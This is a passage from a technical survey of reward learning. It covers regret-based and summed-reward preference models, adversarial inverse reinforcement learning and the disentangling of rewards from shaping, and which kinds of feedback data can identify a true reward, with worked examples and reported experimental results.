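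With training sets of about 18 to 90 preferences, rewards learned with the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both always did. The summed-reward model had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers had collected some of the data solely to help it. Without those data, it produced policies worse than random driving.

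The subjects knew the rewards and had practised the task, which makes it easier to recognise good decisions, but the researchers designed the task so that the best route is hard to see from most positions. Regret also takes more computation to use, because V* and Q* change whenever the learned reward does. Knox and colleagues approximated them with a set of policies prepared in advance, and their reward function had only six parameters.

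*Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes another case in which people's preferences did not follow summed reward. Five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots and could see each segment's return above its clip. In some comparisons, most of them still chose the segment with the lower return because the other one looked clumsy or indirect. This counts against the summed-reward model but does not clearly support the regret model, since a movement can look clumsy and still be optimal.

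### Why summed reward often works anyway

Methods based on summed reward have trained many successful agents, which is surprising if people judge by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. The negative of a step's regret is the optimal advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s). When a method models preferences as depending on summed reward but they actually depend on regret, it learns the optimal advantage.

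In the two-cell task, V* is 0.9 in s0 and 1 in s1. The advantages are therefore −0.9 for quitting from s0, 0 for advancing, −1 for quitting from s1 and 0 for finishing. Shaping the true reward with V* as the potential gives the same values. An agent trained with these values as rewards learns the optimal policy easily, because the best action in each state has the highest immediate reward.

This works only if the best action in every state has a value of exactly 0, and a learned approximation may be slightly off. If the values around a loop add up to more than 0, the agent can earn more by circling forever than by finishing the task. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend skipping reinforcement learning and choosing the action with the highest learned advantage. Hejna and colleagues' contrastive preference learning fits a policy directly to the comparisons. *Implicit Safety Alignment from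 Crowd Preferences* (2026) adopts this method to avoid the difficulties of reinforcement learning.

These shortcuts have a drawback for anyone who wants the true reward. Advantages may be wrong once the environment changes, like the reward recorded for the blocked passage in the two-cell task.

### Teachers with mistaken beliefs

Judging by regret requires knowing what optimal behaviour would be. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) show in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that a teacher's mistaken beliefs can mislead the learner. In their example, a robot has to reach a treasure on a grid. Segment A moves left and has a reward of −1, while segment B has a reward of −2 but brings the robot closer to the treasure. A teacher who wrongly believes that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right, near the treasure, will prefer A. A learner that knows the grid and assumes that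 the teacher does too will conclude that there is a large reward on the left.

Marklund and Van Roy instead score each segment by its bootstrapped return,

summed reward + V(end),

where V is the teacher's own estimate of future reward, right or wrong. The algorithm learns both the reward and V from the choices. In the example, it can attribute the preference for A to a high V at the left edge and still learn that the teacher only wants the treasure.

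The reward recovered from a teacher's preferences between trajectory segments provably expresses her goals, even if her beliefs are false, under two assumptions. The first is that she prefers the segment whose imagined continuation she likes better. The second is that she expects the effects of any segment to fade eventually, which does not fit tasks with irreversible mistakes.

Marklund and Van Roy support the claim that people look ahead by citing Christiano and colleagues' observation that learned rewards were positive for behaviour that usually precedes high reward. But Christiano and colleagues offered this observation to explain a result with 1,400 synthetic comparisons, which followed summed reward exactly, so the reward model must have learned to reward such behaviour from correlations in the data. The human raters in Enduro are better evidence that people look ahead.

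Several recent papers examine what teachers know and expect. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between summed reward and regret, arguing that regret requires the teacher to understand all the dynamics. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) defends regret but says that a preference can reverse if the teacher expects an unfinished segment to continue badly. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) notes that the continuation also depends on which agent is acting. An action that would be excellent for an optimal agent may be poor for the agent in the segment, and a learner that ignores this can mistake the segment for optimal behaviour.

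### Changing how people compare

Another option is to keep the formula and change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery task by displaying each segment's regret or summed reward next to it. People's choices moved significantly towards whichever quantity they saw. This only shows that people can be influenced, because nobody would know the true reward to display in a real application.

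Training is more practical. Groups of ten people learned to calculate either regret or summed reward, and their choices then followed that quantity more closely. Yet the rewards learned from the group trained in summed reward were comparatively poor, which the researchers attribute to summed reward's problems with identifiability. When other groups trained on the delivery task and then judged a different one, only the training in summed reward significantly affected their choices. Calculating regret seems to have tired people out. Even so, regret fitted untrained people's choices better than summed reward fitted the choices of people trained to use it.

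Rewording the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices significantly towards summed reward. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" didn't move them significantly towards regret, perhaps because they were already close to it. Each group had only nine people.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that future systems could deliberately collect judgements of both outcomes and decisions. A system would then learn, for example, that winning a lottery is better than losing it but that buying the ticket was a mistake.

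## Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Regression and preference comparison both need people to judge the agent's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs only a record of someone doing the task well, and such records often exist already. A delivery company, for example, may have years of driving logs that an algorithm can learn from.

Experts can demonstrate behaviour that they would find hard to score. A driver merging into heavy traffic constantly adjusts speed and distance, but probably couldn't say how many points each adjustment deserves. Demonstrations also contain good behaviour from the start, whereas a rater comparing clips of an untrained agent may wait a long time to see any.

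The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the expert's action in each state. Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that this needs a lot of data because errors compound. A small mistake leads the agent into states that the expert never visited, where it makes further mistakes. A cloned policy is also specific to the circumstances in which the expert acted. AIRL tries to recover a reward that the agent can retrain on when those circumstances change.

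### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

IRL is ambiguous because many policies are consistent with a limited set of demonstrations, and many rewards make the same policy optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstrations.

Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, models the expert as someone who usually, but not always, does the best thing. If the dynamics involve no chance, the probability that the expert produces trajectory τ is

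p(τ) = exp(G(τ)) / Z,

where G(τ) is the return and Z is the sum of exp(G) over all possible trajectories. This extends the Bradley–Terry formula from a choice between two segments to a choice among all trajectories. The zero reward no longer fits everything, because it now predicts that the expert acts at random.

In the two-cell task, quitting at once and advancing then quitting both return 0. Advancing and finishing returns 1 without discounting, which Fu and colleagues also omit from their derivation. The model gives these three trajectories probabilities of 21%, 21% and 58%. A learner instead infers rewards from how often each trajectory occurs. If 90% of the recorded runs finished and the rest were split evenly between the other two trajectories, the reward for finishing would have to be log 18, or about 2.9, because 18/(18 + 1 + 1) = 0.9. As with preference comparisons, the occasional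 worse choices determine the scale of the reward. If the expert always finished, the fitted reward would grow without limit.

When the dynamics involve chance, the formula also includes the probability of each transition, so that a lucky outcome doesn't count as the expert's choice:

p(τ) ∝ p(s_0) Π T(s′ | s, a) exp(r(s, a)).

AIRL builds on a version that Ziebart published in 2010, in which the expert maximises the expected return plus the entropy of the policy at each step. The entropy is the average of −log π(a | s) over the policy's actions, and it is highest when the policy spreads its choices evenly. The best policy for this objective is

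π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), with V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)),

where the sum runs over the actions. Q and V are "soft" versions of Q* and V*, which count future entropy as well as future reward. In cell s1, Q is 0 for quitting and 1 for finishing, so V is log(1 + e), or 1.31. The expert finishes with probability exp(1 − 1.31), or 73%, and quits with probability 27%.

Taking logarithms gives log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). The right-hand side is the soft version of the optimal advantage, which the previous section used to measure the return lost by taking an action. So in this model, an action's advantage is the log probability that the expert takes it.

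To fit a reward, the algorithm searches for the parameters θ that make the demonstrations most probable. The gradient of their average log-probability is

E_expert[Σ ∇r(s, a)] − E_model[Σ ∇r(s, a)],

where the first average is over the demonstrations and the second, which comes from Z, is over the trajectories that the model predicts under the current reward. Each update raises the reward where the expert goes and lowers it where the model expects the expert to go. The two terms cancel once the predictions match the demonstrations.

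The second average takes the most computation, because computing it exactly requires finding the best policy for the current reward, and the reward changes after every update. Ziebart and colleagues computed it with dynamic programming, which requires known dynamics and a small number of states.

### From likelihood to a discriminator

AIRL trains a policy alongside the reward and uses the policy's behaviour in place of the model's predictions. Its set-up comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator network produces imitations and a discriminator network learns to tell them from real examples. In AIRL, the generator is the policy and the real examples are the expert's steps.

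Finn and colleagues had shown in 2016 that maximum-entropy IRL could take this form, with a discriminator that judges whole trajectories. When Fu and colleagues implemented that proposal, it failed on all but the simplest of their benchmark tasks, because the discriminator easily overfitted to whole trajectories and gave the policy a poor training signal. AIRL's discriminator judges single steps instead:

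D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / [exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s)].

D is the estimated probability that a step came from the expert. The learned part is f, while π(a | s) is the probability that the generator itself gives to the action, which the algorithm can look up. Training repeats three steps:

1. The generator policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories.
2. Logistic regression adjusts f so that D is high for the expert's steps and low for the generator's.
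3. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the generator, with log D − log(1 − D) as its reward.

The formula for D makes this reward simple. Since D/(1 − D) = exp(f)/π, taking logarithms gives

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s).

The average of −log π is the entropy, so the generator maximises f plus entropy. The expert in the maximum-entropy model has the same objective, with f as the reward. Fu and colleagues also show that the discriminator's gradient equals an estimate of the likelihood gradient above if the generator is optimal for the current f. In practice, the generator is never fully optimal, so the gradients match only approximately.

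Suppose that in cell s1, f has reached log 0.73 for finishing and log 0.27 for quitting, but the generator chooses each half the time. D is then 0.73/(0.73 + 0.5), or 0.59, for finishing and 0.35 for quitting. The generator's rewards are log(0.73/0.5) = 0.38 and log(0.27/0.5) = −0.62, so it learns to finish more often. When it finishes 73% of the time, both rewards are zero and its policy stops changing.

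At that point the generator behaves like the expert, and the best any discriminator can do is to output ½ for every step. Setting D to ½ gives exp(f) = π, and since π now equals the expert's policy π_E,

f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

So at the optimum, f is the expert's advantage function.

### The contrast with GAIL

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon published in 2016, also alternates between training a generator and a discriminator, but its discriminator is an ordinary network without a built-in formula. It too outputs ½ for every state and action once the generator matches the expert. It then contains no information about which actions are better, so an agent couldn't learn the task by training on it from scratch.

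AIRL's discriminator also ends at ½, but its formula includes π, so f must equal log π to produce that output. As a result, f preserves the expert's preferences between actions. Fu and colleagues treat GAIL as a method for copying a policy rather than learning a reward, and their transfer experiments move GAIL's trained policy directly to the new environment.

### Separating the reward from the shaping

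An advantage function may be wrong once the environment changes, because it rewards an agent for doing what the expert did, even if those actions no longer work.

Fu and colleagues call such a reward entangled with the dynamics. They call a learned reward disentangled with respect to a set of dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in the set.

The shaped two-cell reward is entangled if the learner stores it by state and action. Once a wall blocks the passage, pushing against the wall forever is worth 9 instead of 0.

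AIRL's remedy is to split f into two learned functions:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The terms with h have the form of potential shaping, and g is a reward that depends only on the current state. Training the discriminator fits g and h together. Afterwards, the user discards h and retrains agents on g alone.

To see why this can work, suppose that the dynamics involve no chance and the true reward r(s) depends only on the state. The advantage is then r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), and f has to equal it. One solution is g = r and h = V, so that h absorbs everything that depends on where actions lead. To check for other solutions, set the two expressions equal and rearrange them:

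γ[h(s′) − V(s′)] = [r(s) − V(s)] − [g(s) − h(s)].

The right-hand side depends only on s. The difference h − V must therefore have the same value in every state that the agent can reach from s in one step. If this reasoning connects all the states, h − V is a constant c everywhere, and substituting it back gives

g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)c.

The learned g is the true reward plus a constant.

Fu and colleagues' decomposability condition requires every state to be linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C.

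A chessboard on which an agent moves one square up, down, left or right at each step doesn't satisfy the condition. The squares the agent can reach from any given square all have the same colour, so no link joins the two colours. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 1 on white squares and 0 on black ones, the shaping term is −1 whenever the agent leaves a white square and 0.9 whenever it leaves a black one. This depends only on the state, so g can absorb it, and no demonstration on this board will reveal the error. If the agent later gains the ability to stand still, it can collect 0.9 per step on a black square, again for a discounted total of 9. If the expert had been able to stand still during the demonstrations, a white square would have led both to itself and to black squares. This would have linked the colours and ruled out the error. Fu and colleagues mention adding such self-transitions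 as one way to satisfy the condition.

They also prove two theorems for true rewards that depend only on the state. If the dynamics are decomposable, any state-only reward that produces the expert's policy equals the true reward plus a constant, and is therefore disentangled for all dynamics. Conversely, a reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only.

The added constant can still change the best policy if episodes can end early, as it did in the two-cell task.

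Random transitions cause a further problem, because the term γh(s′) depends on the next state, which the expert did not know when choosing the action. No g and h can then make f equal log π_E for every outcome, unless the possible outcomes are equally valuable. Fu and colleagues describe f in this case as a single-sample estimate of the advantage. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise limits the exact result to deterministic dynamics and a state-only reward, and calls the split approximate otherwise.

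### The original experiments

Fu and colleagues trained all their experts on a known reward and then hid it from AIRL. They began with small problems that had 16 states, 4 actions and randomly drawn transition probabilities. The reward was 1 for any action in one particular state and 0 in every other state. AIRL with a state-only g recovered this reward up to a constant. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL learned a shaped advantage function instead.

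The researchers then drew new transition probabilities and computed the best policy for each learned reward. The state-only reward led to optimal behaviour, while the reward on states and actions led to behaviour only slightly better than random. The state-only version worked here even though the transitions were stochastic and the exact result requires deterministic dynamics.

In a larger task, a simulated point had to reach a target in a small maze, passing a wall on the left during training and on the right during testing. Only AIRL with a reward on states alone consistently led agents to the target. Versions with a reward on states and actions learned to reward the old path, which the wall now blocked. GAIL's copied policy had the same difficulty and scored −29.9, while the method based on whole trajectories scored about −40.

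The other transfer task changed the agent's body. An "ant", a simulated four-legged robot, learned to run, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. Agents retrained on AIRL's state-only reward turned to face forwards and crawled on their hind legs, a gait that did not appear in the demonstrations. They scored 130.3 on average over five runs, 41% of the 315.5 scored by agents trained on the true reward. AIRL was the only method that got the ant to move forwards. GAIL's copied policy scored −58.8, and the whole-trajectory method scored about −44.

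On four benchmarks without any change of environment, AIRL imitated the expert about as well as GAIL did. Each method received 50 demonstrations.

| Task | GAIL | AIRL, reward on state and action | AIRL, reward on state only | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −226.0 | −204.7 | −221.5 | −179.6 |
| Ant | 1358.7 | 1238.6 | 1089.3 | 1537.9 |
| Swimmer | 140.2 | 139.1 | 136.4 | 141.1 |
| Half-cheetah | 1642.8 | 1839.8 | 891.9 | 1811.2 |

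The restriction to states cost little in three of the tasks, but it halved the score of the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot.

### When the true reward depends on actions

Qureshi and colleagues argue that the restriction is a serious drawback, because most practical rewards penalise some actions. Rewards for simulated robots usually penalise large forces, for example, and a function of the state alone can't represent that penalty.

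Qureshi and colleagues repeated the two transfer tasks with five runs each. In the maze, agents scored −8.07 with AIRL's state-only reward, −19.28 with a reward on states and actions, and −4.98 with the true reward. The ant with disabled legs scored 175.51, 46.12 and 432.66, in the same order. This supports the original finding that the state-only version transfers better, and on the ant it again reached 41% of the score obtained with the true reward. They reported that ants trained on the state-only reward moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over, as expected if nothing penalises force.

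Their own method keeps a reward on states and actions but replaces the freely learned h with an estimate of empowerment, a measure of how much the agent can influence what happens next. It scored −7.01 in the maze and 348.43 on the ant. These results don't contradict the theorem that fully disentangled rewards must be state-only. The theorem assumes that the true reward is state-only and requires success under all dynamics, whereas the experiment tested one change per task. The researchers also had an interest in showing that their method beats AIRL.

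In their plain imitation experiments, state-only AIRL did much worse than in the original ones. It scored 121.10 on the half-cheetah, down from 891.9, while AIRL with a reward on states and actions scored 1826.26 in the new experiments. They used 20 demonstrations instead of 50, which may explain part of the drop.

Venuto and colleagues (2020), in *oIRL*, also report weak transfer for AIRL. AIRL scored 134.3 on an ant with one shortened leg, compared with 335.4 for training on the true reward, and −11.6 on an ant with legs of double length, compared with 142.9. However, they moved the trained policy to the new body and did not retrain an agent on the learned reward. Their scores therefore measure how well AIRL's policy works in a new body and provide little evidence about the learned reward.

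### Which algorithm trains the generator

AIRL can update the generator with any reinforcement learning algorithm, and Fu and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation. Several later teams replaced it with soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from fewer interactions, and found that the rewards transferred poorly.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend AIRL by attributing its problems to SAC. They found that the generator imitated the expert faster and more closely with SAC than with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). To recover a transferable reward, however, they recommend using PPO during AIRL training and SAC only afterwards, to train a new agent on the finished reward.

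They tested this on five transfers, three between mazes and two from a normal ant to one with disabled or lengthened legs, with five runs each. Learning the reward with PPO and then training the new agent with SAC came close to training on the true reward in all five. Rewards that AIRL had learned with SAC performed badly, whichever algorithm trained the new agent. The results held when the researchers took the reward from different points late in training. If they are right, some of the poor results for AIRL came from an unsuitable algorithm.

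Why SAC causes trouble is less clear. SAC adds a bonus for entropy, with weight α, to whatever reward it receives. Zhang and colleagues prove that the recovered reward then contains an extra term,

γα E[log π(a′ | s′)],

which depends on the policy and hence on the original dynamics. But the proof assumes that the expert maximised reward without an entropy bonus while the learner maximises it with one. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes a bonus for both, in which case the term cancels. A simpler explanation is that the generator's reward, f − log π, already includes an entropy bonus. SAC adds a second one, which pulls the generator towards more random behaviour than the expert's.

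Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same recommendation for a different reason. SAC reuses data that older versions of the policy collected, and they argue that correcting for the mismatch makes the updates noisier. PPO trains on data from the current policy. Since SAC and PPO differ both in the entropy bonus and in the reuse of data, the experiments can't separate the two explanations. The TD3 algorithm, which reuses old data but has no entropy bonus, could have separated them, but when Zhang and colleagues tried it, they ran into vanishing gradients while the generator was still learning to imitate the expert.

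### The rank condition

Both 2024 papers also replace the decomposability condition, which critics had called too idealised. Let P be the matrix of probabilities with which the expert moves from each state to each other state, averaged over the expert's actions. The new condition is

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1,

where I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. It means that a potential whose expected value never changes from one step to the next must be constant. Roughly speaking, the condition fails if there are two separate regions in which the expert can end up and never leave.

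Zhang and colleagues give an example with three states. From the middle state, the agent moves to each of the three with probability 1/3, and it never leaves the outer two. All three states are linked through the middle one, so decomposability holds, but P − I has rank 1 instead of 2. The example exposes a gap in the original theorem. If every action in the middle state leads to the same transition probabilities, we can't learn from the expert's choices how the states differ in reward. The argument that all successors of a state must have the same potential works when transitions are deterministic, but when they are random, only the expected potential has to be the same for every action.

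The rank condition is not sufficient, however, although Zhang, Zhou and Zhou call it both necessary and sufficient. The chessboard is a counterexample, because an expert who can move around the whole board satisfies the condition, yet g can still contain the hidden difference between white and black squares. Their proof shows that potentials that add nothing to the reward are constant, but it does not rule out potentials that add a nonzero term depending only on the state.

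They argue that large environments almost always satisfy the condition. If the transition probabilities are random and any state can lead to any other, then as the number of states grows, P − I almost certainly has the required rank. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states supported this. In mazes and robotics, an agent can reach only nearby states in one step, so these assumptions don't hold. The proof allows for a limited number of obstacles, and the simulated results moved further from the random case as the barriers grew wider. The argument therefore doesn't establish that AIRL's remaining problems come only from the algorithm that trains the generator.

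### Demonstrations from several environments

Two ways to remove the ambiguity are to restrict the reward to states and to observe the expert in more than one environment. In the two-cell task, the entangled reward makes pushing at the wall worth 9, which is inconsistent with an expert who often quits when the passage is blocked.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) build on earlier proofs that two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can be enough to identify the reward. They tested maximum-entropy IRL, but not AIRL, on random problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner received 100 demonstrations and was scored by its worst loss of return (including entropy), compared with the expert, across 1,000 unseen dynamics.

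When all the demonstrations came from one environment, the reward learned by IRL led to a loss of 0.18, compared with 0.15 for behavioural cloning, which copied the actions. When the demonstrations came from ten different environments in turn, IRL's loss was only 0.03. Agents trained on GAIL's discriminator as if it were a reward had a loss of 0.27, the highest of any method.

This counts against the claim that a recovered reward works better than copied actions in a new environment, because it did not when the demonstrations came from a single environment. But the rewards in these experiments could depend on both states and actions, while AIRL's guarantee requires a reward that depends only on the state.

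Demonstrations take effort to collect, so Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the environment in which it watches the expert next. It picks the one that should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. With 100 random mazes to choose from, one version of the method did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls cut off every goal, because an expert who moves at random there shows that no reachable square is better than another. More demonstrations can't correct an error in a part of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, and the error remains for any agent that later depends on that part.

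These problems are small enough to solve exactly. For continuous control, *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026) still describes reward transfer as unreliable when an agent meets an unfamiliar combination of dynamics and goal. Its method learns separate representations of the two, so it can combine the dynamics of one task with the goal of another. The paper reports better transfer than earlier IRL methods on simulated robots, with limited supervision from the new task.

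## What each kind of data can reveal about the reward

More data can correct some errors in a learned reward, but not those that come from partial identifiability. To isolate those errors, we assume that the teacher supplies unlimited data and behaves exactly as the learning method assumes. Real teachers do neither, so the results describe the most that a method could learn.

### Rewards that produce the same data

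Skalse and colleagues treat a data source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data a teacher with that reward would produce. For demonstrations, f(R) is the distribution of the expert's trajectories. For comparisons, it is the probability of each answer to each question. Two rewards belong to the same group if f gives the same result for both. Unlimited data narrow the candidates down to the group that contains the true reward, but provide no evidence for one member of that group over another.

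The intended use of the reward is also a function, g, which might return the optimal policies for a reward. The ambiguity is harmless if

f(R_1) = f(R_2) implies g(R_1) = g(R_2)

for every pair of rewards. In words, whenever two rewards produce the same data, they must also lead to the same result in use. The same test ranks data sources. If every pair of rewards that produces the same data under source A also does so under source B, then A is at least as informative as B.

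Information lost at one stage cannot be recovered at a later one. For example, two rewards with the same Q* also have the same optimal policies, so no demonstration by an optimal expert can distinguish them.

Some of the ambiguity comes from potential shaping and positive rescaling, and some comes from what Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution. When an action can lead to several next states, we can raise the reward for one outcome and lower it for another so that the average stays the same. If someone regularly buys lottery tickets, we can infer that a ticket is worth its price to them on average, but not how much they value winning or mind losing, because they choose before the draw and only the average affects their choice.

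The table lists what each data source leaves undetermined. An impossible transition never happens under the dynamics, and an unreachable one cannot occur from any starting state. The last column concerns the true and shaped rewards of the two-cell task.

| Data | What remains undetermined | Separates the two rewards? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact labels on transitions | Rewards of impossible transitions | Yes |
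| Exact returns of complete trajectories | Shaping with a potential of zero in every starting state; rewards of unreachable transitions | No |
| Noisy comparisons of segments | Rewards of impossible transitions | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state; rewards of unreachable transitions | No |
| Noiseless comparisons of segments | Positive rescaling; rewards of impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that preserves the order of the rewards and which of them are zero | Yes |
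| Noiseless comparisons of complete trajectories | At least shaping with the same potential in every starting state, positive rescaling and rewards of unreachable transitions | No |
| Soft-optimal demonstrations | All potential shaping; S′-redistribution; rewards of unreachable transitions | No |
| Optimal demonstrations | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal in the states the expert visits | No |

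"Noisy" means that the teacher follows the Bradley–Terry model, and "soft-optimal" means that the expert follows the maximum-entropy model that AIRL relies on. For optimal demonstrations, Skalse and colleagues assume that the expert takes each optimal action at least some of the time. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, because every action would then be optimal and the expert would have tried them all.

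Most of these sources can be ranked by how much they reveal about the reward. Exact labels and noisy comparisons of segments reveal the most, followed by returns of complete trajectories, noisy comparisons of complete trajectories, soft-optimal demonstrations and finally optimal demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity if neither is at least as informative as the other. No two sources in the ranking meet this condition, so demonstrations, for example, add nothing if a learner already has unlimited exact returns. Noiseless comparisons of segments are outside the ranking, and soft-optimal demonstrations do complement them, because the comparisons rule out redistribution and the demonstrations provide information about magnitudes.

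### The two-cell task again

In the two-cell task, the true reward is 1 for finishing from s1 and 0 for every other move. The shaped reward is 0.9 for advancing, −1 for quitting from s1 and 0 for the other two moves. As before, a label on the advancing move distinguishes the two rewards, but returns of complete trajectories from s0 do not.

Noisy comparisons of segments can also distinguish the true reward from the shaped reward. If the segments are single moves from s0, one advancing and one quitting, a teacher with the true reward picks each half the time, while a teacher with the shaped reward picks advancing 71% of the time. But if the teachers compare only complete trajectories from s0, they choose with the same probabilities.

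Starting some episodes in s1 would help reveal the shaping, because the teacher could then compare finishing from s1 with advancing and finishing from s0. The true returns are 1 and 0.9, while the shaped returns are 0 and 0.9, so a teacher using the true reward would usually disagree with one using the shaped reward. Shaping can therefore go undetected only if the potential is the same in every starting state.

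Under both rewards, a soft-optimal expert advances from s0 with probability 76.5% and finishes from s1 with probability 73%, although the soft value of s1 is 1.31 under the true reward and 0.31 under the shaped one. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) describes this as a fundamental limit of demonstrations. Demonstrations show exactly how an expert ranks the actions within a state, but not how good that state is compared with others.

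Demonstrations from an optimal expert, who always advances and finishes, reveal still less. They show only that finishing is better than quitting in s1 and that advancing and then finishing is better than quitting in s0. A reward of 0.99 for quitting from s1 would fit them as well as a reward of 0.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that the reward is exactly identifiable if we also know a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. Suppose we know that quitting earns 0 in both cells. If a soft-optimal expert finishes 73% of the time in s1, the reward for finishing must be log(0.73/0.27), or about 1. In s0, the expert advances 76.5% of the time, so the value of advancing must be log(0.765/0.235) = 1.18. This equals the discounted soft value of s1, 0.9 × 1.31, so the reward for the advancing move itself is 0. With the two quitting rewards known,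 the demonstrations let us recover all four true rewards.

### Why noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones

A teacher who compares outcomes without ever making a mistake reveals only the order of their returns (ordinal information), not the sizes of the differences (cardinal information). She ranks three outcomes the same way whether their rewards are 0, 1 and 1.5 or 0, 1 and 10. But a 50/50 gamble between the best and worst outcomes has an expected reward of 0.75 in the first case and 5 in the second, so a certain reward of 1 is better than the gamble only in the first case.

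A Bradley–Terry teacher's answers depend on how far apart the rewards are. When choosing between the two better outcomes, she picks the best one 62% of the time if their rewards are 1.5 and 1, and 99.99% of the time if they are 10 and 1.

Skalse and colleagues' proof recovers every reward from such rates. It has the teacher compare each single transition with an empty segment, which has a return of 0. If she prefers the transition with probability P, then

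R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) log[P/(1 − P)],

where β measures how closely her choices follow the returns. If she prefers finishing to nothing 73% of the time and β is 1, finishing has a reward of 1. The theorem takes β as known. If it is not, the learner cannot distinguish a careful teacher with small rewards from a careless one with large rewards. Only the overall scale is then uncertain, and that doesn't affect which policy is optimal.

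The comparison with an empty segment also fixes the zero point. Comparisons between equally long segments cannot do this, so they did not reveal the subtraction of 2 from every reward in the two-cell task. Comparisons between segments of different lengths do reveal it. A teacher who compares quitting from s0 with advancing and then finishing prefers the two-move segment 71% of the time before the subtraction and 29% after it. Systems that show people clips of equal length therefore get less information than the table suggests.

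The result also depends on the exact form of the noise. If a teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time regardless of the gap's size, her answers again reveal only the order. Even with the right kind of noise, measuring large gaps takes a lot of data. A gap of 9 produces about one mistake in 8,100 answers, and a gap of 19 about one in 180 million, so for any realistic number of comparisons, a teacher facing such gaps is effectively noiseless.

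A teacher who never makes mistakes can still reveal how much better one option is than another if the questions involve trade-offs. Skalse and colleagues use von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem on rational choice under risk to show that a teacher's ranking of gambles over complete trajectories determines the trajectories' returns, up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. Comparisons between segments of different lengths can also provide this information. If γ is 0.9 and a teacher is indifferent between one step of action B and two steps of action A, then B must be worth 1.9 times as much as A. Whether such ties exist depends on the environment.

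All of these results assume that people judge segments by summed reward. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that regret has better identifiability properties, which Knox and colleagues proved for optimal policies. But summed reward is more informative if the goal is to recover the reward itself. Regret depends only on the optimal advantage, and Skalse and colleagues prove that the advantage leaves all potential shaping and S′-redistribution undetermined. Comparisons based on regret therefore cannot resolve these ambiguities, even if their noise is ideal. In the two-cell task, each move has the same regret under the true and shaped rewards, so these comparisons cannot distinguish the two rewards.

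### When the ambiguity matters

Most of the ambiguity is harmless if the agent will act in the environment where the data came from. Skalse and colleagues find that labelled trajectories, noisy comparisons and demonstrations all contain enough information to compute an optimal policy for that environment. Noiseless comparisons may not contain enough, because of gambles like the one above.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves a stronger result for soft-optimal demonstrations. As long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same, any reward that fits the demonstrations gives the correct difference in value between any two policies. In cell s1, finishing is worth 1 more than quitting under both the true and the shaped reward. A designer could therefore use either reward to decide how much to pay for a better policy.

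The situation is different if the dynamics change. Suppose the passage in the two-cell task sticks on 10% of attempts to advance, leaving the agent in s0. The true reward is 0 for both outcomes, but a learner could infer a reward of 1 for getting through and −9 for getting stuck. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−9) = 0, so an expert with this reward would behave exactly like one with the true reward.

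Now suppose the passage wears out and sticks half the time. Under the inferred reward, the agent loses an average of 4 per attempt, so it quits at once. Under the true reward, it should keep trying, and quitting lowers its return by about 0.82.

Skalse and colleagues' theorem on transfer says that this can happen with any reward and any change of dynamics. Pick any state and action whose outcome probabilities have changed, and pick any number. Some reward function fits all the original data and gives that action exactly that average reward under the new dynamics. The proof generalises the calculation for the passage. If x is the reward for getting through and y the reward for getting stuck, the demonstrations require

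0.9x + 0.1y = 0,

and we can additionally demand that

0.5x + 0.5y = L

for any L we like. Two different probability distributions always give two independent equations, so a solution exists. With L = −4, it is x = 1 and y = −9.

The theorem applies to every source that we could compute from a Q-function, which includes all demonstrations in the table. It does not apply to labels or noisy comparisons of segments. A single exact label on a stuck attempt would have shown that its reward is 0, not −9. Labels lose this advantage if the passage never stuck while people were labelling, because getting stuck was then an impossible transition and no source in the table provides information about its reward. The agent's behaviour will then depend on how the reward model happens to generalise.

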